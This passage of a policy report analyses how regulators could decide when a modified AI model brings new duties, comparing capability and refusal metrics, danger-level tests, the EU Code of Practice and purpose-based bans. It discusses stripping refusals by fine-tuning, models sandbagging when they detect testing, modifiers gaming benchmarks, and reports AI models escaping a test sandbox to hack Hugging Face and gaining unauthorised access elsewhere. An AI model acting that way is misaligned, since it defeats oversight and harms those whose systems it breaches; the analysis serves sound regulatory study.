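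When removing refusals does change the profile, it may be because the modifier was clumsy. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples damaged a Llama model's general knowledge far more than fine-tuning on 100, without making it any more willing to help with harmful requests. The more damaged model would be more likely to exceed a distance threshold, even though it would be less useful to a criminal. Removing the refusals without damaging anything else would produce a more dangerous model at a smaller distance from the original.

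The four abilities also leave out knowledge. ADeLe has five knowledge scales, including one for the natural sciences, but Pacchiardi and colleagues use only the four abilities for simplicity and expect to lose little sensitivity. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the omission is more serious for assessing risk, because someone who trained a filtered model on the missing biology would mainly be adding knowledge. Including the natural sciences scale would be an easy improvement.

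### Agreement on individual questions

Two models can have the same ability scores and still get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues' second method therefore compares individual answers, using a measure called CAPA. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to study what happens when AI models grade or train one another. It is defined as

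κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher scores mean that the models are more alike. On multiple-choice questions with n options,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions the two models get right. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer.

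Suppose the original and modified models each answer 100 questions with four options. Each gets 70 right, and they give the same answer to 85. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52, so CAPA's κ is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The modified model is as accurate as the original, but κ is below 1 because the two models answer 15 questions differently.

The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect a change in confidence even when the chosen answer stays the same. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is c_obs, and p₁ and p₂ become the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option.

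Using the probabilities a model gives to each option makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones. When it is compared with an exact copy of itself, observed agreement (c_obs) and expected agreement (c_exp) are both 0.52, so the score, κ, is 0. Goel and colleagues prove that the score stays below 1, and don't consider this a problem because the score approaches 1 for models that are confident and correct. But a regulator couldn't treat a low score as proof of change. It would have to compare the modified model's score with the original's score against itself, or use the simpler version that counts only the chosen answers.

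On general knowledge questions, CAPA would probably miss lost refusals for the same reason the profile does. But a regulator could instead send both models harmful requests and record whether each model refuses or helps. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, the original refuses 94, and the modified version refuses 25 of those 94 and nothing else. They agree on 31 requests, chance agreement is 0.28, and κ is 0.04. The low κ shows that the behaviour has changed, but the fall from 94 refusals to 25 is easier to understand and also shows the direction of the change.

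Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA for deciding when a modified model counts as new, because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do. CAPA would need a huge collection of benchmarks to cover that breadth, and a narrow set would represent only part of the model's behaviour. They accept that CAPA would suit a regulator worried about narrow changes, and many of the modifications that matter most for safety are narrow.

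### Measuring tendencies as well as abilities

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile, because a model's risk can change while its abilities stay the same. They leave this to future work, and some of them took it up in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. The paper assigns each question a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. A system whose tendency has strength θ makes the right choice with probability

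P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a sets how sharply the probability changes near the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. The probability is highest midway between the limits, about 50% at each limit, and close to zero far outside them. Given a system's choices on many questions, researchers can find the value of θ that fits best.

A scale for refusal could run from −3, for a model that helps with everything, to +3, for one that refuses everything. A request for a nerve agent recipe might have limits of −1 and +3, meaning that a model scoring between them would respond correctly and only a very compliant model would supply the recipe. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program might have limits of −3 and +1. An original model at 0.5 would handle both correctly. A version without refusals, at −2.5, would answer the second question but also supply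 the recipe. The two models would be 3.0 apart on this scale, compared with 0.1 on the whole capability profile.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Its four scales cover a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. In October 2026 Romero and colleagues released scales for 28 propensities, drawn largely from research on human personality, needs and values. These don't include refusal either, but the scales for psychopathy and benevolence might detect some of the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found after training models on insecure code.

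The new scales also need more testing. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended range of suitable tendencies, and GPT-5.1 judged the suitable range for each question without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues point out that this comparison only checks whether the material is consistent, and they have not yet used the material to score an AI system.

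The four earlier scales have been better tested. The researchers told twelve models to adopt each tendency at different strengths, and the measured scores usually tracked the instructed strengths closely. But this test used prompts rather than fine-tuning, and one estimate for o1 failed completely, giving −13.7 with an error of 393 on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3.

Two of the twelve models allow a comparison before and after real fine-tuning, because DeepSeek made one by training the other, Llama 3.3, on R1's solutions. Without any instructions, their scores differ by 0.14 for colour, 0.17 for risk, 0.33 for extraversion and 0.42 for answering beyond one's knowledge, a total of 1.06. The last difference reflects a shift from slightly overconfident to slightly cautious. So fine-tuning for reasoning may change tendencies as well as abilities, though differences this small could partly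 be noise.

Without waiting for a refusal scale, a regulator could compare how often each model gives harmful replies to the same requests, as Qi and colleagues did. This rate depends on which requests the testers choose, a weakness that a proper scale is meant to fix. But almost any reasonable set of requests would be enough to detect a change as large as the one Qi and colleagues found.

The refusal score and the four ability scores should have separate thresholds rather than a single threshold for their total. One point of refusal and one level of reasoning are different units, so the total would depend on how the designers happened to number each scale. Even with separate thresholds, a distance only measures how much a model has changed. Deciding whether it has become dangerous requires tests against fixed danger levels.

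### Can compute or data predict the change?

Testing every modified model is slower than counting FLOP, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies. Besides compute, they list the money spent, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how far the weights moved or how many of them changed. Their protocol for choosing among these takes one method of modification at a time:

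1. List the measures that describe the method, such as compute and number of examples for LoRA.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profiles before and after.
5. If one measure, or several together, predicts the distance well enough, convert the chosen distance threshold into a threshold for that measure.

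For example, researchers could compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test whether the number of bits predicts the distance between the original and compressed models' behaviour. Training compute couldn't predict this distance, because compression needs no training. Regulators wouldn't have to study every modification method, since Pacchiardi and colleagues think a few popular methods account for most modified models.

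They proposed the protocol but didn't run it, and the 2026 papers on propensities by some of the same researchers don't report a run. Experiments done for other purposes hint at what a run might show. In Guo and colleagues' results, more training of the same type did more damage to general knowledge, but LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning even when it used far more compute. This supports studying each method separately.

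Even within one method, the quality of the data could make the prediction unreliable, as Ye and colleagues' experiments with good and poor examples suggest. A study that varied only the number of examples might find a clear relationship that no longer held once someone chose better data. Useful experiments would have to include data chosen by people trying to get the largest change with the least compute.

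A more basic problem is that the fourth step checks proxies against the capability profile, which barely reflects lost refusals. Compute could therefore pass the test by predicting changes in ability very well, yet fail to identify the runs that remove a model's safeguards. Researchers could fix this by also measuring refusals before and after each experiment, which would add little to the cost.

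### Who would run the tests, and on what?

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say who should run the tests. The modifier is the obvious choice because they have the finished model, but they also have a reason to report a small change. ADeLe's questions are public, so a modifier could add the original model's answers to the training data. The new model would then look almost unchanged on both the profile and CAPA. A regulator or independent tester could keep some questions secret, but would need enough staff to test models from thousands of modifiers.

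According to the Joint Research Centre's companion study, results would be more comparable if testers fixed the prompts and settings in advance, gave every model the same tools, and published their code. They should also reword some questions, check for test questions in the training data, and guard against models that deliberately underperform. For a modified model, testers also have to run the original through the same tests under the same conditions. The original's provider could do this once and publish the profile, so that modifiers don't each have to repeat the work. Otherwise, someone using a closed model might find that its developer has withdrawn the original or doesn't reveal the probabilities that the full version of CAPA needs.

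It is also unclear which version to test when a model keeps learning from its users, since there is no finished version. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model on someone's laptop that gradually adapts to that person's habits. They count this as modification if the weights change, but not if the software only stores notes and adds them to the prompt. If the weights do change, a regulator would have to choose a testing schedule.

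### What testing would cost

The computing is fairly cheap. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* let most models write up to 2,000 tokens per question, and some reasoning models up to 16,384. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need at most 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP to answer all 16,108 questions at the lower limit, and 3.7 × 10^19 at the higher one. If chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, this would cost roughly $10 to $50 at the lower limit and $100 to $400 at the higher one. Reading the questions and having other models grade the answers would cost extra. A lighter version of ADeLe gives nearly the same profiles with fewer questions.

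Still, even the test that needs less compute could use over three times as much as the 1,000-example fine-tuning run. More importantly, every modifier would have to run the test, including the great majority whose models had hardly changed. Under a compute rule, those people would only need to do one multiplication. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the testing "moderately burdensome", which seems fair for a company but optimistic for a hobbyist who has never evaluated a model. A regulator could exempt small runs, but that would bring back the compute threshold, along with the risky modifications it misses.

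### Setting the threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy choice and don't suggest a number. They say policymakers would need data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 would cover the model tuned for reasoning and the compressed model, but not the model without refusals. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover models that appear to differ from the original only because of measurement error.

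The companion study shows how much such choices can matter, although it applies ADeLe to a different question, whether a model is general-purpose. Of the 15 models it lists, eight have an average ability of at least 3.5, four reach 4.0 and one reaches 4.5. The study says a threshold of 4.0 captures models people intuitively consider general-purpose and gives GPT-4o as an example, but the average it reports for GPT-4o is 0.1 below that threshold.

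ADeLe would also need harder questions to measure changes to today's leading models. They are much stronger than OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which already averaged above 5, where ADeLe's grades end. New questions can extend the scale without changing what the lower levels mean.

### Repeated small changes

Behavioural distance works better than compute for a chain of modifications, provided that everyone measures from the same original model. Suppose five people modify a model in turn, each raising its reasoning score by 0.2, and the threshold is a change of 0.5. The third person crosses the threshold because the model's score is then 0.6 above the original's, although no one would cross it if each version were compared only with the previous one. Each person can check this using the original's profile, without knowing how much compute the earlier modifiers used.

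The third person might reasonably object that their change was no larger than the first two. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, a modifier's duties should be limited to their own modification, so the third person would have to document only the last 0.2. But if the model had become dangerous, testing that change alone would make little sense, because the danger would come from all three changes together.

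Changes in opposite directions cancel out. If one person raises reasoning by 0.6 and the next lowers it by 0.6, the first becomes a provider and the second does not, because the profile is back where it started. That seems right if the model has returned to its earlier behaviour. But if the second person had also removed the model's refusals, the distance would still be zero.

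## Testing the modified model for dangerous abilities and working safeguards

A regulator mainly needs to know whether a modified model is dangerous now, whereas comparing it with the original shows how much it has changed. A danger-level trigger tests for danger directly. The regulator sets a level in advance, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and a modifier takes on duties if the finished model exceeds it.

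Suppose a biology test is scored out of 100 and the danger level is 60. A modification that raises a model's score from 58 to 61 crosses that level, while one that raises a weaker model's score from 15 to 50 doesn't, although it changes the model far more. When several people modify a model in turn, whoever takes it past 60 triggers the duties, and nobody needs to know what the others did.

Duties should not depend on ability alone. If they did, and the original model already scored 70 but its developer relied on refusals to prevent misuse, everyone who modified it would take on duties, including someone who taught it to write limericks. The test therefore also has to cover the safeguards. Someone who removed the model's refusals would then have duties, but someone who taught it to write limericks would not, as long as it still refused to help with weapons.

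### Danger levels in European rules

The AI Act already has a roughly similar trigger. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

This power could cover a model that someone had greatly improved with little compute. But a model is judged against the most advanced models of the day, so the level it must reach rises as they improve. An open model that could help a novice build a weapon might not be designated because the leading closed models could do much more. It is also unclear who would take on the duties for a modified model. A modifier who used less than a third of the original compute isn't normally a provider, and the original developer may have had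 nothing to do with the change.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has more detailed rules. Independent experts drafted its part on systemic risk, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories divide each of the main risks into tiers by what a model can do, and describe the protections each tier requires. They choose the tiers themselves, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

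Signatories must assess a model again when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed its capabilities or propensities. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. This duty applies however little compute the change used. A signatory that destroyed its own model's refusals by fine-tuning on 100 examples would have to reassess the model before release, but a stranger who did the same to a downloaded copy would not, because the Code binds only providers and the one-third rule keeps the stranger from becoming one.

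### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

The Code lets signatories skip some of the work for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. Signatories must also know of no difference in its propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. They don't need outside evaluators for a model that meets these conditions.

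*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer can show that the largest model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protections, it can rely on the largest model's safety work for the smaller ones too.

Regulators could adapt this test for downstream modifiers, but many of them would struggle to use it. The Code requires access to all the information needed for a full assessment of the earlier model, including its weights. A previous draft assumed that anyone modifying an open-source model had enough information, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The final text omits this assumption, and people who download a model's weights usually don't get its training data or the developer's full test results.

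The same submission proposed a more lenient benchmark rule, under which a modified model would pass if it scored no higher than the original in most categories. A model that had improved only at biology could then pass. But forbidding an increase on any benchmark would cause false alarms. If an unchanged model has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin of error on each of 20 independent benchmarks, it has a 64% chance of exceeding it on at least one. The final Code deals with this by letting signatories disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

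Lost refusals would probably not show up on the benchmarks, so detecting them depends on the condition about propensities and safeguards, which covers only differences that the signatory knows about. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data could weaken refusals, and a developer who fine-tuned on such data without testing for this might believe that nothing had changed. A rule for modifiers should require them to measure refusals, not just report losses they have noticed.

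### California's reporting duty

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but it does not require a particular test. The report covers basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

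The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model might, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers decide which test results would indicate such a risk.

Larger frontier developers decide which modifications are substantial. Each must explain its method in a published safety framework and follow it. Developers could comply using different measures, such as a danger level or an amount of compute. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, and the law doesn't define "substantially modified" for them.

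Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. The remaining checks include whistleblower protections and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Most downstream modifiers' models would fall into one of those categories.

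### Companies' own danger levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used fixed danger levels since 2023. The first version of its policy required protections at each level, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this structure with risk reports covering all its deployed models. In May, it refined how it updates its assessment of an individual model between reports.

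The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps some fixed levels. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a level. A company can accept that imprecision when it judges its own models, but a law that imposes fines needs a more exact definition, because a modifier has to know which score would make them liable.

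Anthropic also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so each release wouldn't need its own. This would help modifiers a great deal. For example, a developer could test its model with many kinds of LoRA fine-tuning and publish the range of fine-tuning for which the results stayed below the danger level.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned the model and tested the result against its High danger level. OpenAI had the staff, the hazardous test questions and its own reinforcement learning methods, but few downstream modifiers have any of these.

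### What the test would contain

The Code requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. For each one, testers would first measure how well the model does hazardous tasks. In biology, they could give the model exam questions or ask it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They could also run an uplift study, in which some novices plan a task with the model's help, others plan it without the model, and experts compare the plans.

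Testers would then measure refusals by sending the model harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised. A small set of requests isn't enough to establish a low failure rate. If the model complies with 3% of harmful requests, a test of 100 would still find no failures about 5% of the time. If it complies with 1%, testers need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

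The last part is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out the model's full abilities. Under the Code, testers must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. For example, they might fine-tune it, give it tools or let it reason for longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their elicitation. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and biology or other weapons-related tests that count a success if any of five attempts works.

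These choices can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. A model that completes a task in 20% of single attempts succeeds at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. If the danger level were 50%, the model would be below it with one attempt and above it with five. A law that sets a danger level therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of fine-tuning, as well as the score.

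Refusals can provide real protection when a company runs the model on its own servers, but a high refusal rate means little when anyone can download the weights, since training on another 100 examples could remove the refusals. Testers of an open model should therefore remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model can then do. If the original developer has done this and the model stayed well below the danger level, someone who only removes its refusals is unlikely to take it past that level and shouldn't need to repeat the test. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that require little ability, such as making sexual images of children.

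### Can a low score be trusted?

A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it didn't see the answers in training, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety because the testers may have prompted the model poorly. For example, OpenAI's released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test only because it refused to reply.

Even expert testers miss things. According to its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities. To avoid rushed work, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A modifier who had to test every new version before release would be under much more time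 pressure.

Measurement error matters most near the danger level. If that level is 60% and a model's true score on a 100-question test is 58%, the model has about a 38% chance of scoring at least 60%. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 11%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty and for weak elicitation. A regulator could set the trigger at 50% when the real concern is 60%, though this would cause more false alarms.

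Tests have also become harder to interpret as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its danger level for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for each future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on such judgements. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most modified models are much weaker than Opus 4.6, so a short test would be enough for many of them. Modifications of the strongest open models would be harder to judge, and mistakes about them would do the most damage.

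A model may also detect that it is being tested, and then deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks or refuse harmful requests more often than it would in ordinary use. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its safety standard for misaligned models, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Fine-tuning the model on some correct answers might expose deliberate underperformance on ability tests. This would help less with refusals, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that testers want to measure.

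In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Stolen answers would make a test score meaningless, although the break-in itself demonstrated serious hacking ability. The incident is also a reason not to require every modifier to run dangerous tests independently, because OpenAI failed to contain its models and a hobbyist with a capable model and an internet connection might do worse.

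Some modifiers would try to hide what their model can do. They could fine-tune it to give wrong answers to recognisable test questions, then submit that version and publish another. A regulator could use secret questions and require the submitted weights to match the published ones exactly. But the modifier could still publish a few short examples that others could use to train the model to answer correctly again.

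### Testing to find out whether to test

If a law requires thorough testing only when a modified model is dangerous enough, modifiers have to do that testing to find out whether the law requires it. A compute threshold avoids this circularity because modifiers can calculate their compute before they start.

The Code offers signatories a partial solution. They run light, often automated tests at trigger points, which they can define by such things as time, training compute or stage of development, and move on to a full assessment if the results call for it. A similar sequence for downstream modifiers could look like this:

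| Stage | What the tester does | Effort | When to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the original | Looks up how it scored after serious elicitation | Minutes | The original came near the danger level, or nobody tested a similar modification |
| Automated screen | Sends 300 harmful requests and 1,000 questions on hazardous subjects | Under an hour on one chip for generating the answers | The score is near the level, or refusals fail |
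| Test with elicitation | Removes refusals, adds tools and allows repeated attempts | Days of skilled work | The model may pass the level |
| Full evaluation | Brings in specialists and outside evaluators | At least 20 working days for most risks and methods | Not applicable |

The estimate of screening time assumes the 70-billion-parameter model, 500 tokens for each reply to a request and 1,000 for each answer to a question. The total is 1.15 million tokens, which would require about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP at 2 operations per weight per token. If chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed, generating this text would take 14 to 54 minutes of chip time and cost less than $2. Grading the replies would cost more.

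The 20 working days for the full evaluation come from the Code, which treats that as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. If three specialists spent 20 days on each of the Code's four risks, at an assumed $1,000 a day each, the evaluation would cost $240,000. The training run that produced s1 cost about $14. A law that required every modifier to complete the last stage would end most small projects, whether or not they were dangerous.

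Screening reduces the number of full evaluations, but false alarms could still overwhelm the testers. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama counted at the end of 2024 are dangerous. A screen that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 4,680 models, of which 720 are dangerous. If three people need 20 days to fully evaluate one model for one risk, evaluating all the flagged models for that risk would take about 1,300 person-years.

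Looking up the original model's test results first would reduce the work most. If 95% of the models came from originals that remained far below the danger level even after elicitation, the number flagged would fall to about 234 and the work to about 64 person-years. Regulators would miss some modifications that added an unanticipated ability, so they would have to revise the exemptions when a new method appeared. For instance, they might have withdrawn many exemptions when DeepSeek released R1 and made its reasoning available for distillation.

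The sequence only partly removes the circularity, because someone still has to decide who runs the screen. A law could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a model that came near the danger level to run the screen, or it could make hosting platforms such as Hugging Face responsible. At $2 a model, generating answers from all 80,000 Llama versions would cost at most $160,000 if none were larger than 70 billion parameters. Neither rule would cover somewho modified a model and never published it.

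### Who should supply the tests and pay for them

Making modifiers pay is fair in one sense, because they chose to change the model. But the cost of a full evaluation depends little on the size of the modification, so a student would face much the same bill as a large company. Modifiers also benefit from a low score on dangerous tasks, and most lack the expertise to run the evaluation. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' experience in a relevant field.

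Original developers already have the tests and know their own models best, so they could run a testing service. A modifier would send in its weights and get back a result without seeing the questions. Keeping the questions secret matters more here than in a test of general ability, because a reader might learn something dangerous from some of them. However, a developer might be stricter with a competitor's modification than with its own, and a modifier might not want to hand over commercially valuable weights.

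A public institute would have less of a conflict of interest. It could keep its test questions secret, test on secure computers and charge small modifiers little or nothing. The Code already allows small and medium-sized signatories to ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Such a body could in principle provide tests as well as enforce rules, but it would need many specialists, who are scarce.

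### What the AI Office could manage

The EU's experience since August 2026 gives some idea of what a public body could handle. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The unit responsible had 36 staff in late July. In 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from leading AI companies.

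The AI Office sent its first information requests within weeks, to more than 30 companies according to Mills. Mätzler reports that it also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

But its reported enforcement has consisted mainly of asking companies for information. After the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face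 incident from a company blog post.

By November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. A danger-level trigger for modifiers would add declarations from thousands of people to those from a few dozen companies.

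If all 36 staff only tested modified models, they could complete about 130 full evaluations a year, each covering one risk. That might be enough for the few very large modifications, such as Composer 2.5, and for some smaller ones that were popular or had drawn complaints. For most of the others, the AI Office would have to rely on screening by someone else. If it chose cases by download count, it would often find a dangerous model only after thousands of people had downloaded it.

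## Judging a modification by its purpose, its data or its kind

An office with 36 staff could read declarations about far more models than it could test. Modifiers could declare what they want a model for, what data they trained it on, or what kind of change they made. They usually know these things before they start, so they could predict their duties almost as well as under a compute test. But a declaration is only useful if somebody can check it and if the declared fact is related to the danger.

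### Purpose in the rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act already uses purpose to decide when someone who changes an AI system takes on a provider's duties. These rules cover systems, such as a finished recruiting tool, while the one-third rule covers the models inside them. Providers of high-risk systems must do a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

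According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot and builds a tool to rank job applicants by their CVs. The company writes a prompt template and changes no weights, so it uses no modification compute. The company still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown. The company will then have to assess and document its tool, while someone who removes the same model's refusals and posts the weights may have no duties.

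Purpose is a sensible test for recruiting tools, because the harm they do, rejecting people unfairly, can happen only if somebody uses them for recruiting. The test works less well for general-purpose systems, which have no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose, and a strict reading would turn many ordinary users into providers. An AI agent might also take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

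Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system's purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk. But a provider can write that exclusion in one sentence. Under Article 25, a provider who clearly rules out high-risk uses also avoids having to help whoever later turns the system into a high-risk one. Providers of general systems therefore have good reason to include the exclusion, whatever their systems can do.

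Purpose is a worse guide to the risk from weapons or cyberattacks. A biologist might fine-tune a model on virology papers to help design vaccines and then publish the weights. The biologist could truthfully declare that purpose, but the declaration would not bind the people who downloaded the model.

### The bans on tools for making sexual images

Purpose has been a more useful test for tools with few or no legitimate uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). AlgorithmWatch strongly supports the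 ban in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) and points out that existing law mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms.

Providers may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make this material, but a ban based only on purpose would miss general image generators. Earlier in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The ban therefore also covers a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification".

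The recitals of the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. When people get around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, which depend partly on how it released the system. A company can quickly change the filter on an image generator it runs on its own servers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

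The ban applies to modifiers however little compute they use. Someone who fine-tunes an open image model to undress people in photographs, and sells access through a website, breaks the ban because of the modification's purpose alone. Fine-tuning the same model for swimwear adverts could also break the ban if the training weakened the model's safeguards and the modifier sold access without adding others.

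It is less clear when the original provider is responsible for what a modified copy does, because the amendments don't define "significant technical modification". If the phrase refers to effort, a short LoRA run is not significant, and a provider whose safeguards fail after such a run might be breaking the ban. The same run could be very significant if the phrase refers to effect, and then only the modifier would be responsible. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans.

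Someone who posts only weights might also argue that the ban doesn't apply. The ban covers AI systems, and according to an earlier recital of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. However, the new recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to cover at least some of them.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, avoids this problem. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights would seem to count. The maximum sentence is five years. The word "adapt" directly covers people who modify models,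 and the offence requires no minimum amount of training.

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May, says the offence targets models that people have optimised to make hyper-realistic abuse images, often with the likeness of real children. It adds that such models were not yet illegal. In late August, the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

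### Checking a declared purpose

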